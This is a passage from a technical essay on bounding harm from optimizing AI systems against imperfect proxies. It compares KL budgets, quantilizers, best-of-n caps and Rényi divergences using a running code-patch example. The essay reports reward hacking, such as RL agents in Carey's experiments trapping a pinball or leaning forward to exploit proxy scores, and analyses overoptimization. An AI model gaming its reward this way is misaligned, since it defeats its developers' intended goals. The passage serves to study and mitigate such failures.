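A tilt that treats all harmful outputs alike has exactly this divergence. The worst case is therefore the x above p that solves kl(x‖p) = ε. With p at one in a million, the solutions are:

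| KL budget in bits | Worst-case harm probability | Limit from Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0085 | 0.1% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.86% | 19% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 59% |
| 5 | 29% | none |
| 10 | 55% | none |
| 19.9 | 100% | none |

A budget of 10 bits, about what the system needs to find working patches reliably, allows a harm probability as high as 55%. Guaranteeing that the probability stays below 0.1% requires a budget of about 0.0085 bits, over a thousand times smaller. Pinsker's inequality is far too loose here, since it would require a budget of about three millionths of a bit for the same guarantee.

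This is because KL averages the logarithm of the ratio under P, so a large ratio adds little to the divergence if the system rarely produces the outputs that have it. To produce a harmful patch once in a thousand outputs, an adversary (anyone who chooses P to do the most harm within the budget) must make harmful patches 1,000 times more likely, a log ratio of about 10 bits. Because these patches are only one output in a thousand, they add only about 0.01 bits to the divergence. All other outputs become slightly less likely, which brings the total down to 0.0085 bits.

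If the adversary produces harmful patches 55% of the time, they are about 550,000 times more likely than under the base distribution, a log ratio of 19.1 bits. KL divergence weights this log ratio by the 55% probability, which gives 10.5 bits. The other outputs are less than half as likely as under the base, which subtracts half a bit and leaves a total of about 10 bits.

A safer base distribution helps surprisingly little. If harm occurred once in a trillion draws from the base instead of once in a million, a budget of 10 bits would still permit it 27% of the time, which is about half the worst case for the less safe base. The improvement is small because the budget needed to reach a given harm probability grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of harm under the base.

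A common approximation also fails for rare harm. Sabbaghi and colleagues derive it for reward. Applied to harm, it says that for small budgets the worst-case increase is roughly the standard deviation of harm multiplied by √(2ε). In the patch system at 0.0085 bits, it gives a worst case of 0.011%, about nine times too low, because it assumes a small tilt and here the tilt multiplies the odds of harm by a thousand.

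Optimizing a proxy can make harm common at a low KL divergence even if nobody aims at harm, because a scoring error on one rare kind of output is enough. A defender of KL could argue that the worst case is unrealistic because training optimizes the proxy, not harm. This holds if harmful patches score the same as working ones, since the tilted distribution then makes both about a thousand times likelier and harm stays near 0.1%. But if the proxy gives working patches 1 point, harmful patches 2 and all others 0, a tilt that multiplies the weight of working patches by 1,000 multiplies that of harmful ones by 1,000 squared, or a million. A third of all outputs are then harmful, at a divergence of only 8.4 bits. The 10-bit quantilizer keeps harm to about 0.1% even in this case, so the KL figure alone doesn't show which system is safer.

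### How true reward rises and falls

The best-known measurements of overoptimization against KL come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgments would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so they replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those pairs. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

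They used best-of-n and reinforcement learning (RL), which repeatedly adjusts a model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell. With d as the square root of D_KL(P‖Q), the curves that fit best were

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- RL: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods. For best-of-n, the slope is zero at d = α/(2β), which is the peak, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For RL, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Bigger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. The size of the optimized model mattered little, since versions with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

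Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). This is good evidence that KL tracks overoptimization within one method. Results on individual questions were less regular. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge. The best of 100 was a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge, showing that the gold scores were also an imperfect proxy.

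RL needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model, and its KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In RL, each step builds on the last, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms, noting, for instance, that a tiny, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behavior. The two methods looked more alike when plotted by proxy score, although RL reached a higher gold peak.

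At a given KL, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score, so it worked like stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also expected their curves not to hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

The curves describe average quality over ordinary prompts. A harm that occurs once in a million outputs would barely change that average even if it became a thousand times more common, so the peak of a curve is not evidence of what KL budget is safe against rare harms.

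### How much data a budget needs

*Direct alignment* methods train a model on human comparisons without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits the curves for these methods. The paper used GPT-4's preferences between answers to measure quality, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require an explicit proxy score that someone can inspect.

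Aouad and colleagues worked out how the useful budget depends on the amount of comparison data. Their model treats the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and carries no information about the rest, so the best the system can hope for is roughly the highest of 2M draws. Combined with the KL limit, this gives

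gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 · min{ε, ln(1 + 2aM)})

where ε is the KL budget in nats and a is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A larger budget than the logarithm adds nothing to the limit, and it gives the system room to exploit the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget that grows like ln(aM), which is one extra bit each time the data doubles.

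They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the peak gold score under best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. A formula linear in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels were wrong. An exponentially tilted version of the model gave nearly the same results as best-of-n. For the smallest proxies, a formula linear in ln M fit about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than that for the square root.

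This rule applies to average reward, and the KL budget it gives can be far too high to prevent rare harm. If every answer were relevant, the recommended formula would allow about 18 bits for 300,000 comparisons. In the patch system, 18 bits of KL would permit harm more than 90% of the time.

### KL penalties in practice

KL penalties became standard with RL from human feedback, in which a model trains against a learned reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as part of the reward used to train InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now common for training reasoning, scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Its original objective also has a KL term, and according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), popular training software still uses the same direction of KL by default.

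Many recent recipes for training reasoning models nevertheless drop the KL penalty. *Magistral* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the French company Mistral, removes it because the model moved far from its starting point anyway, and because keeping a copy of the starting model to compute the penalty took computing power that the developers thought unjustified. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty to zero because it would discourage behavior that the base model rarely produces, such as stopping its reasoning early. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that a learned reward model needs the penalty because it is trained on outputs close to the base model's, while a program that checks answers does not. That argument depends on the checker having a complete specification.

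Other recipes keep a KL penalty. *iGRPO* (2026) applies one to every token and still raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests from 75.4 to 78.2. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a larger penalty delayed the collapse of training but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed in an experiment that gave rewards only at the end of a task. The KL term used there measured divergence from a recent snapshot of the model, though, so it steadied training without tying the model to a trusted base.

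*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared several ways of applying the KL penalty to models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Smaller penalties gave better results in ordinary training. When the model generating the training answers lagged well behind the model learning from them, training was unstable without a penalty, and two of the four versions stabilized it. Periodically replacing the reference model with a newer one can also close the performance gap between larger and smaller penalties, but the penalty then no longer limits the distance from the original base.

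They also found that the gradient in the usual GRPO implementation reduces D_KL(Q‖P) for each token, although the implementation appears to reduce D_KL(P‖Q). The difference is large for rare harm, because D_KL(Q‖P) is an average over outputs from the base distribution Q, which are hardly ever harmful. In the patch system, raising the harm probability to 55% takes 10 bits of D_KL(P‖Q) but only about 1.2 bits of D_KL(Q‖P).

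Even a correctly implemented penalty doesn't keep the divergence within a budget, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. The final divergence can therefore be known only by measuring it. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly released family of models, shows the divergence growing gradually during RL as the reward rises.

Most current algorithms limit how far each update can move the model from the recent version that generated the training data, but many small updates can still carry it far from the base. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, argue that even these per-update limits should not rely on the ratio of new to old probability. A token that goes from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 has a ratio of 100, but very little probability has moved. They prefer to limit the absolute change, which gives rare tokens more freedom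 and made training more stable in their experiments. With an absolute limit of 0.2, their example for an earlier method of this kind, a token could go from one in a million to one in five without reaching the limit.

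## The case for capping every probability ratio

A KL budget of 10 bits permits a harm probability as high as 55% because it limits only the average log ratio. A cap limits each ratio. If P(x) ≤ k · Q(x) for every output x, then no output or group of outputs can become more than k times as likely as under the base distribution. A cap of 1,024, which is also 10 bits, limits the probability of a harmful patch to about 0.1%.

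A safer base also helps far more under a cap than under a KL budget. If harm occurred once in a trillion draws from Q, the same cap would limit its probability to about one in a billion, compared with 27% under the KL budget.

### The quantilizer's cost bound

The argument for caps in AI safety comes from Taylor's quantilizer (2016). In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) calls the quantilizer the first formal proposal for handling systems that score well on a stated goal but fail at the intended one.

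A quantilizer multiplies the probability of most outputs in its top fraction q by 1/q. Outputs right at the threshold may get a smaller multiple, and everything below the threshold gets zero. In every case P(x) ≤ Q(x)/q. Now let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all outputs gives

E_P[c] = Σ P(x) c(x) ≤ Σ [Q(x)/q] c(x) = E_Q[c] / q

Expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base, which is 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The proof doesn't use the proxy, so the bound holds even if the proxy ranks the most harmful outputs highest. The cost also doesn't have to lie between 0 and 1, so the bound still applies if one output in a billion does a million times as much damage as an ordinary mistake.

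Capping every ratio at k is also necessary to keep expected cost within k times the base's when we don't know which outputs are costly, because the guarantee must then hold for every possible cost function. If a cost function assigns 1 to a single output x and 0 to all others, the guarantee becomes P(x) ≤ k · Q(x). The same argument applies to every output, so every ratio must be capped. A limit on an average of the ratios is not enough unless it is strict enough to imply this cap.

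The bound also covers indirect strategies. A system that only has to reach a good enough score could do so by building a second system that maximizes the score. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, a quantilizer will avoid this if handing the decision to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution.

### Why quantilizing gains the most score

Among the distributions that satisfy a given cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score. Each output can have at most k times its base probability, so to maximize the expected score, we give the highest-scoring output its maximum probability, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1. That happens after the top 1/k of the base distribution.

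To prove it, let P* be the quantilizer with q = 1/k, let t be the score at its threshold, and let P be any other distribution with the same cap. Then

E_P*[r] − E_P[r] = Σ [P*(x) − P(x)] · [r(x) − t]

Subtracting t from every score makes no difference because both distributions add up to 1. For outputs that score above t, P* is already at the limit, so neither bracket is negative. For outputs that score below t, P* is zero, so neither bracket is positive. For outputs that score exactly t, the second bracket is zero. No term in the sum is negative, so P cannot have a higher expected score than P*.

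This matches the earlier result for KL, where the exponentially tilted distribution gains the most score for a given divergence. A tilted distribution also caps the probability ratio if the score has an upper limit, but the cap can be very loose. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) extends the bound on harm to any rule that reweights the base by some factor L(x). Harm can increase by at most the largest value of L divided by the average of L under Q. In the earlier example, where harmful patches scored 2 points and working ones 1, the tilt gave harmful patches a weight of a million, and the average weight was about 3. Harmful patches therefore became about 333,000 times as likely, which is the most the bound allows.

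### Rules that look cautious but have no cap

A simpler way to keep a system near its base might be to give likely actions a bonus. The system would pick the action with the highest value of r(x) + λ ln Q(x). This resembles a KL penalty, but expanding the penalty shows what is missing:

E_P[r] − λ · D_KL(P‖Q) = E_P[r + λ ln Q] + λ · H(P)

Here H(P) is the entropy of P, which is higher when P spreads its probability over more outputs. The bonus rule drops this last term, so it no longer rewards variety, and the system can put all its probability on one action. That action's ratio is then 1/Q(x), which has no upper limit.

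Suppose the harmful patch is a single string that Q produces once in a million draws. The working patches come in a million variants, each of which Q produces once in a billion draws. Together, the working patches are a thousand times as common as the harmful one, but each variant is a thousand times rarer. If all the patches get the same proxy score, the bonus favors the harmful one, and the system returns it every time unless λ is large enough to make a useless patch the best choice.

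Carey applies this objection to every method that chooses one action by a weighted sum of optimization and imitation. As the number of possible actions grows toward a continuum, each action's base probability goes to zero, so the worst-case loss from always choosing the same action grows without limit. The worst-case loss is also unlimited for any rule that sometimes takes an action the base never takes.

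Adding randomness doesn't necessarily help. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that observe the wrong reward in some states, for example because of a faulty sensor. In one example, a single action leads to a good state worth almost 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1 but is really worth 0. If there are many actions, a soft-max agent, which chooses better-looking actions more often, ends up in the corrupt state nearly all the time. So does an ε-greedy agent, which takes the best-looking action except for occasional random ones. An agent that picks at random among the states that appear to have high reward, rather than among actions, ends up in the good state half the time.

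The benefit comes from the choice of base distribution. A quantilizer that drew from the actions would do as badly as the soft-max agent, because nearly all of its base distribution leads to the corrupt state.

Everitt and colleagues also derived a bound for the agent that draws from states. They assumed that the agent can stay in any state and that high true rewards are common (for example, at least half the states have a true reward of at least ½). If a fraction f of the states is corrupt, the agent's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most 1 − (1 − √f)². With 0.1% of states corrupt, that is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same conditions, an ordinary reward maximizer or a Bayesian agent that tried to correct for the corruption could lose nearly all the possible reward.

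They acknowledge that it may seem odd for randomness to improve a worst case. It helps because an optimizer seeks out whatever looks best, and errors that inflate the reward make corrupt states look best, so the optimizer tends to choose them. Randomness would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random. Quicksort, a sorting method that is slow on a few input orders, has the same weakness, and programmers protect it by shuffling the input first.

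### When hidden rewards can also be positive

The cost bound assumes that whatever the proxy misses is a cost. Carey dropped that assumption. In this setup, an action's true performance is its proxy score plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative. Human demonstrations serve as the base distribution. The demonstrators may leave things out of the proxy, but their behavior has to reflect those things reasonably well, so the average hidden reward of the demonstrations is at least −ℓ. Carey then looked for the strategy with the best guaranteed performance.

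| Limits on the hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Quantilizing | its average proxy score − ℓ/q |
| Never below −c, no upper limit | Optimizing or imitating, whichever is better | highest proxy score − c, or the demonstrations' average score − ℓ |
| No limits | Imitating | the demonstrations' average score − ℓ |

The top row is Taylor's original result, with the hidden loss as the cost function. If the hidden reward can be as high as a positive number c, quantilizing still has the best guarantee, but that guarantee is lower by (1/q − 1)c. Imitation is the quantilizer with q = 1, and it remains the best choice if a smaller q would raise the proxy score too little to offset the growth of ℓ/q.

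In the middle row, the worst possible loss is c, so an optimizer can accept it and take the highest score. The guarantee for any compromise between optimizing and imitating is no better than a weighted average of their two guarantees, so it can't beat both.

In the bottom row, a large hidden gain on some actions can conceal a large hidden loss on others. Suppose one patch in a thousand has a hidden benefit of 1,000 units and another one in a thousand has a hidden cost of 1,000 units. These cancel out on average, so the base distribution looks harmless. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 might draw only the harmful patches and lose 1,000 units every time. This loss is within the cost bound, because the costs alone average 1 unit per draw from the base distribution and the quantilizer has multiplied that average by 1,000. It also no longer draws the beneficial patches that offset those costs.

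A developer who relies on a cap therefore has to judge the base by its gross harm rather than its net performance. In the patch system, gross harm is one in a million, and the 0.1% limit holds whether or not other patches have hidden benefits. Gross harm is harder to estimate when ordinary actions have large effects in both directions. MIRI lists such cases, along with repeated games, among the situations in which Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly.

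### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three modified video games and simulations, each with a proxy that an optimizer could exploit.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | True goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | how far right the car is | reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | how far the robot leans forward | stay upright and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | game score | game score without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

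Carey recorded the car demonstrations by hand and shared the work on the hopping robot with a student volunteer. The pinball games came from an existing collection of human play. To approximate a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q, for values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared the results with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

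The reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers got better true scores than these agents in every task.

The quantilizers had mixed results compared with plain imitation. On the Hopper task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, but those with larger q did only slightly better. On Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Video Pinball is the only task where the theory's guarantee applies, because trapping the ball can only reduce the true score. The experiments support quantilizing over maximizing a bad proxy, but they give little reason to prefer quantilizing to imitation.

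One likely problem is a shortage of data, since the top 1% of the pinball demonstrations is about four games. Carey also notes that a trained network only approximates the quantilizer's distribution, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it. A network that imitates the top 1% of demonstrations may make some behavior far more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, or do things the base distribution never produced.

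### The cap in best-of-n

Drawing samples and selecting among them avoids this problem. Best-of-n can return an output x only if x is among its n draws, and the probability of that is at most n · Q(x). So best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under Q, however it ranks the draws.

The exact probabilities lead to the same cap. Let b be the probability that a draw from Q scores no higher than x, and let a be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, then b − a = Q(x), and Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n returns x with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. Factoring gives

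bⁿ − aⁿ = (b − a)(bⁿ⁻¹ + bⁿ⁻²a + … + aⁿ⁻¹) ≤ n · Q(x)

because the second bracket has n terms and none exceeds 1. The ratio comes close to n only for rare outputs near the top of the ranking.

For the KL divergence, it helps to replace each output's score by its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1. If each output is individually rare, percentiles of draws from Q are spread evenly, and the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln u under that density is −1/n, so

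D_KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. For example, if the base is a fair coin and heads scores higher, best-of-n returns heads almost every time for large n. The true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n is small enough that the n draws are unlikely to include the same output twice.

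Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the limit to proxies that give several outputs the same score and to continuous outputs. Mroueh also derived limits for other divergences:

χ² ≤ (n − 1)²/(2n − 1)

D_α ≤ 1/(α − 1) · ln [nᵅ / (α(n − 1) + 1)]

As α grows, the second limit approaches ln n, the log of the cap. For n = 1,024, the limits are 8.56 bits for KL, 9.00 bits for order 2 and 10 bits for the max-divergence. The KL limit is never more than 1.44 bits below the log of the cap.

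This makes KL much more informative for best-of-n than in general. In the patch system, a distribution with a KL divergence of 8.56 bits could produce harmful patches up to 48% of the time, but best-of-1,024, which stays within the same KL limit, produces them at most 0.1% of the time. This guarantee comes from the sampling procedure, so it doesn't apply to a model trained to the same KL.

To see how much score a cap gives up, suppose proxy scores under Q follow a normal distribution and the harmful patches are the highest-scoring millionth. Three selection rules then compare as follows:

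| Rule | KL in bits | Largest ratio | Average score in standard deviations | Share of harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt | 10 | no limit | 3.72 | 15% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/1,024 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.37 | 0.1% |
| Best of 1,024 | 8.56 | 1,024 | 3.25 | 0.1% |

Switching from the tilt to the quantilizer loses about 9% of the gain in score and makes harmful patches about 150 times rarer.

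A small n is often enough for general answer quality. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n scores higher on the proxy than a single draw from the base at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Going from 9 draws to 99 raises this limit from 90% to 99%, but allows 11 times as much rare harm.

### Caps that follow from sampling

A more general rule draws N outputs from the base, ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top m. On average, x appears N · Q(x) times among the draws. Each appearance has at most a 1/m chance of being the final choice, so

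P(x) ≤ (N/m) · Q(x)

The cap is N/m. Best-of-n is the case m = 1, and with large N and m the rule approaches a quantilizer with q = m/N. The rule doesn't require knowing Q(x) or P(x) for any output, so it works even for a base whose probabilities nobody can calculate, such as a group of human programmers. The bound requires each draw to come from Q and the final choice to be truly random. If the system could steer that choice, the cap would rise from N/m to N.

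Drawing more outputs can make the system more useful without loosening the cap. Suppose the proxy ranks working patches above useless ones. The following rules all have a cap of 1,024 and hence the same 0.1% limit on harm:

| Draws from the base (N) | Picks from the top (m) | Share of outputs from the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 64% |
| 10,240 | 10 | 89% |
| 102,400 | 100 | 97% |

The top 0.1% here consists of the working patches and any harmful ones that score as high. Best-of-1,024 fails about a third of the time because its draws often include no working patch. A larger sample makes this less likely but takes more computation, and each answer in the last row takes a hundred times as many draws as in the first. Every draw must also pass the verifier, so if only one raw proposal in ten does, even best-of-1,024 takes about 10,240 proposals.

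Conversely, sampling from Q can reproduce any distribution P whose ratios P(x)/Q(x) are capped. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) bases its analysis on this method, called *rejection sampling*. Suppose no ratio exceeds M. The sampler draws x from Q, accepts it with probability P(x)/(M · Q(x)), and otherwise tries again. The accepted outputs follow P exactly, and each takes M draws on average. If a trained model's ratios to its untuned base are capped at 1,024, someone could in principle have obtained the same outputs from the base with about a thousand draws each. Unlike the top-m rule, this method requires knowing the ratios.

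A system may stay under a cap for nearly all of its outputs but exceed it for a few. The *E_M-divergence* measures the excess:

E_M(P‖Q) = Σ max{P(x) − M · Q(x), 0}

The excess E_M is zero when the cap M holds everywhere. The probability of harm is at most M · p + E_M, since each harmful output x contributes at most M · Q(x) plus its own excess. With a cap of 1,024 and an excess of 0.1%, harmful patches could make up to about 0.2% of outputs.

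Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this divergence to deal with reward hacking in best-of-n. They measure success by win rate, the probability that an output is truly better than a fresh draw from the base, with ties counting half. They assume that the proxy and the true reward agree on most pairs of outputs from the base. Under this assumption, best-of-n is optimal when n is well chosen, but a larger n makes it pick outputs that the proxy overrates. Adding a penalty based on the E_M-divergence keeps performance optimal and stops it from deteriorating as n grows. This theorem is about average quality, so it supports caps for a different reason than Taylor's bound on rare harm does.

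### When every high-scoring output is harmful

A quantilizer fails if the only way to score well is to do something harmful. Drawing at random from the top fraction then has no advantage over taking the maximum, because every action in the top fraction is harmful.

The cost bound still holds in this case, but it is weak. If harmful outputs fill the top fraction q, they must make up at least q of the base distribution, and multiplying that rate by 1/q gives a limit of 100%. In the patch system, harmful patches are one in a million, so they can't fill the top 1/1,024. The objection does apply to more common harms. If every working patch also makes the program slightly harder to maintain, that harm occurs once in a thousand draws from Q, and a system that reliably solves the task will reliably cause it. Changing q can't fix this, because the fault is in the proxy.

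*Embedded Agency* also warns that tightening the selection by lowering q will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure". If harmful patches have the highest proxy scores, they make up 0.1% of the output at q = 1/1,024, 10% at q = 1/100,000, and all of it at q = 1/1,000,000. The average proxy score rises the whole way, so someone watching only the proxy would see steady progress.

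Selecting outputs by score, for example by drawing from all those that score within 5% of the maximum, puts no cap on the probability ratio. If only a billionth of the base distribution scores that well, every output the rule can return becomes a billion times as likely.

### Why not cut off the very top?

The worst-case argument gives no reason for a quantilizer to skip the most extreme scores, even if they seem the most suspicious. A quantilizer could skip them by drawing from between the 90th and 99th percentiles, for example, but the argument makes no assumption about where the harmful outputs fall in the ranking, so they might lie just below the cut. Skipping the top lowers the expected score without improving the guarantee.

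Always taking the output at exactly the 99th percentile would be worse, because it puts all the probability on one output, as the log-probability bonus does. The probability ratio is then no longer capped.

Cutting off the highest-scoring outputs makes sense when there is evidence that the proxy is least reliable for them. Gillen shows that if the only information about the proxy's errors is a limit on their average size under the base distribution, the best rule is always a quantilizer. Gillen also shows that if the proxy gives a range of plausible values for each output, and there is a limit on how badly those ranges fit the true values on average, the best rule sometimes excludes the highest-scoring outputs because their estimates are too noisy.

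One commenter on the post replied that nearly every way of restraining an optimizer is the best response to some worst case. The choice of restraint should depend on which worst case resembles the real problem. A cap is the right response when harm could be anywhere and only its average under Q is limited, which is roughly the situation when a specification is incomplete.

A small cut barely weakens the guarantee. Removing the top millionth from the 10-bit quantilizer raises the cap on the remaining outputs from 1,024 to about 1,025, and if the harmful patches happen to be the highest scorers, the cut removes them all. A system using the sampling rule can take the same precaution by discarding the best few of its N draws and picking at random from the next m. The cap is still N/m.

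## The case for Rényi and chi-squared divergences

A cap limits every rare output, including the useful ones. Suppose one draw in 100,000 from the base distribution is an exceptionally good patch that also fixes several related bugs. With a cap of 10 bits, a system can produce such patches at most 1% of the time. A KL budget of 10 bits allows them up to 66% of the time, but also allows harmful patches up to 55% of the time. Rényi divergences of intermediate order are a compromise between the two. At order 2, a budget of 10 bits allows the exceptional patches up to 10% of the time and the harmful ones up to 3.2%.

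### How the order changes the limit on harm

Let E be any set of outputs, such as the harmful patches, with total probability Q(E) before optimization and P(E) after it. *Hölder's inequality* limits a sum of products of non-negative numbers. For any α above 1,

Σ f·g ≤ [Σ f^α]^(1/α) · [Σ g^(α/(α−1))]^((α−1)/α)

Take f = P(x)/Q(x)^((α−1)/α) and g = Q(x)^((α−1)/α), and sum over the outputs in E. The left side is then P(E). On the right, f^α equals P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α), which is the term inside the Rényi divergence, so its sum over E is at most e^((α−1)D_α). The other sum is Q(E). Therefore

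P(E) ≤ [Q(E) · e^(D_α)]^((α−1)/α)

*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) uses this bound to protect people whose records are in a database. The standard definition of differential privacy caps the factor by which any output's probability can increase when one person's record changes. Mironov replaces this cap with a limit on a Rényi divergence.

For the patch system, a budget of 10 bits gives these limits:

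| Divergence | Exponent | Worst-case harm if the base rate is one in a million | Worst-case harm if it is one in a trillion | Bits that keep harm to 0.1% (base rate one in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (order 1) | 0 | 55% | 27% | 0.0085 |
| Order 1.5 | 1/3 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.086 |
| Order 2 | 1/2 | 3.2% | 0.0032% | 1.0 |
| Order 3 | 2/3 | 1.0% | 0.0001% | 5.0 |
| Cap (order ∞) | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0000001% | 10 |

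The rows differ because their exponents differ. The number in square brackets, here about 0.001, is the limit a cap would give. At order 2, the limit is the square root of that number, 0.032. As the exponent approaches zero, the limit approaches 1. At order 1 the exponent is zero and the formula gives no limit, so the KL figures come from the separate calculation for yes-or-no harm.

Making harmful patches a million times rarer in the base distribution lowers their worst-case probability a millionfold under a cap, a thousandfold at order 2, and only by half under KL. At order 2, harmful patches can become 32,000 times more likely if their base probability is one in a million, and 32 million times more likely if it is one in a trillion. Mironov considers this dependence on the base probability a practical drawback, because people have to estimate the original risk before they can decide whether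 the increase is tolerable.

The formula is loose for small budgets. With a budget of zero, P equals Q and harm stays at one in a million, but the order-2 formula still gives 0.1%. The last column of the table therefore comes from solving for the worst case exactly.

### A tiny KL divergence with an enormous ratio

Suppose a model copies its base exactly, except that once in a million outputs it returns one string that the base produces with probability 2^−100. The string is now about 2^80 times more likely, so the max-divergence is 80 bits. The KL divergence is only 0.00008 bits, because KL weights the 80 bits by the string's one-in-a-million probability. The Rényi divergence is 40 bits at order 1.5 and 60 bits at order 2.

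*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) writes the Rényi divergence in a form that explains the jump. If Z is the log ratio, in nats, of an output drawn from P, then

e^((α−1)D_α) = E_P[e^((α−1)Z)]

KL is the plain average of Z, whereas the higher orders average an exponential of Z, so a single huge ratio can dominate them. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, then gives

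Probability under P that the ratio is at least M ≤ (e^(D_α)/M)^(α−1)

At order 2 with a budget of 10 bits, at most 0.1% of the outputs can have a ratio of a million or more. The budget permits large ratios, but larger ones have to be rarer.

### When harms differ in size

For order 2, Hölder's inequality is the familiar Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Applying it to the change of measure gives

E_P[h] = E_Q[(P/Q) · h] ≤ √(E_Q[(P/Q)²] · E_Q[h²]) = √((1 + χ²) · E_Q[h²])

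The last step uses the fact that the average squared ratio under Q is 1 + χ², or e^(D_2). Subtracting the averages first gives a slightly tighter version, where σ is the standard deviation of harm under Q:

E_P[h] ≤ E_Q[h] + σ√(χ²)

At 10 bits, χ² is 1,023, so average harm can rise by at most 32 standard deviations. The KL limit for the same number of bits is 3.7 standard deviations, but it applies only to harm with extremes no worse than a normal distribution's. The order-2 limit requires only finite variance. When harm does meet the KL limit's condition, that limit also holds, because the KL divergence never exceeds the order-2 divergence.

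The order-2 bound depends on the square of the harm, so it is looser when the same average damage is concentrated in fewer outputs. Suppose one base does 1 unit of damage in a thousandth of its draws, and another does 1,000 units in a millionth. Both average 0.001 units per draw. A 10-bit cap limits expected damage to about 1 unit for either base. An order-2 budget of 10 bits limits it to about 1 unit for the first base and 32 for the second.

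For other orders α, the same argument uses the average of h^(α/(α−1)). The harm is cubed at order 1.5, raised to the power 1.5 at order 3, and left unchanged under a cap. Lower orders therefore give useful limits only if extreme harms are very rare under the base distribution.

### What the compromise gains

The distribution with the highest expected score under an order-2 budget has a ratio that rises in a straight line above some threshold t:

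P(x)/Q(x) = c · max{0, r(x) − t}

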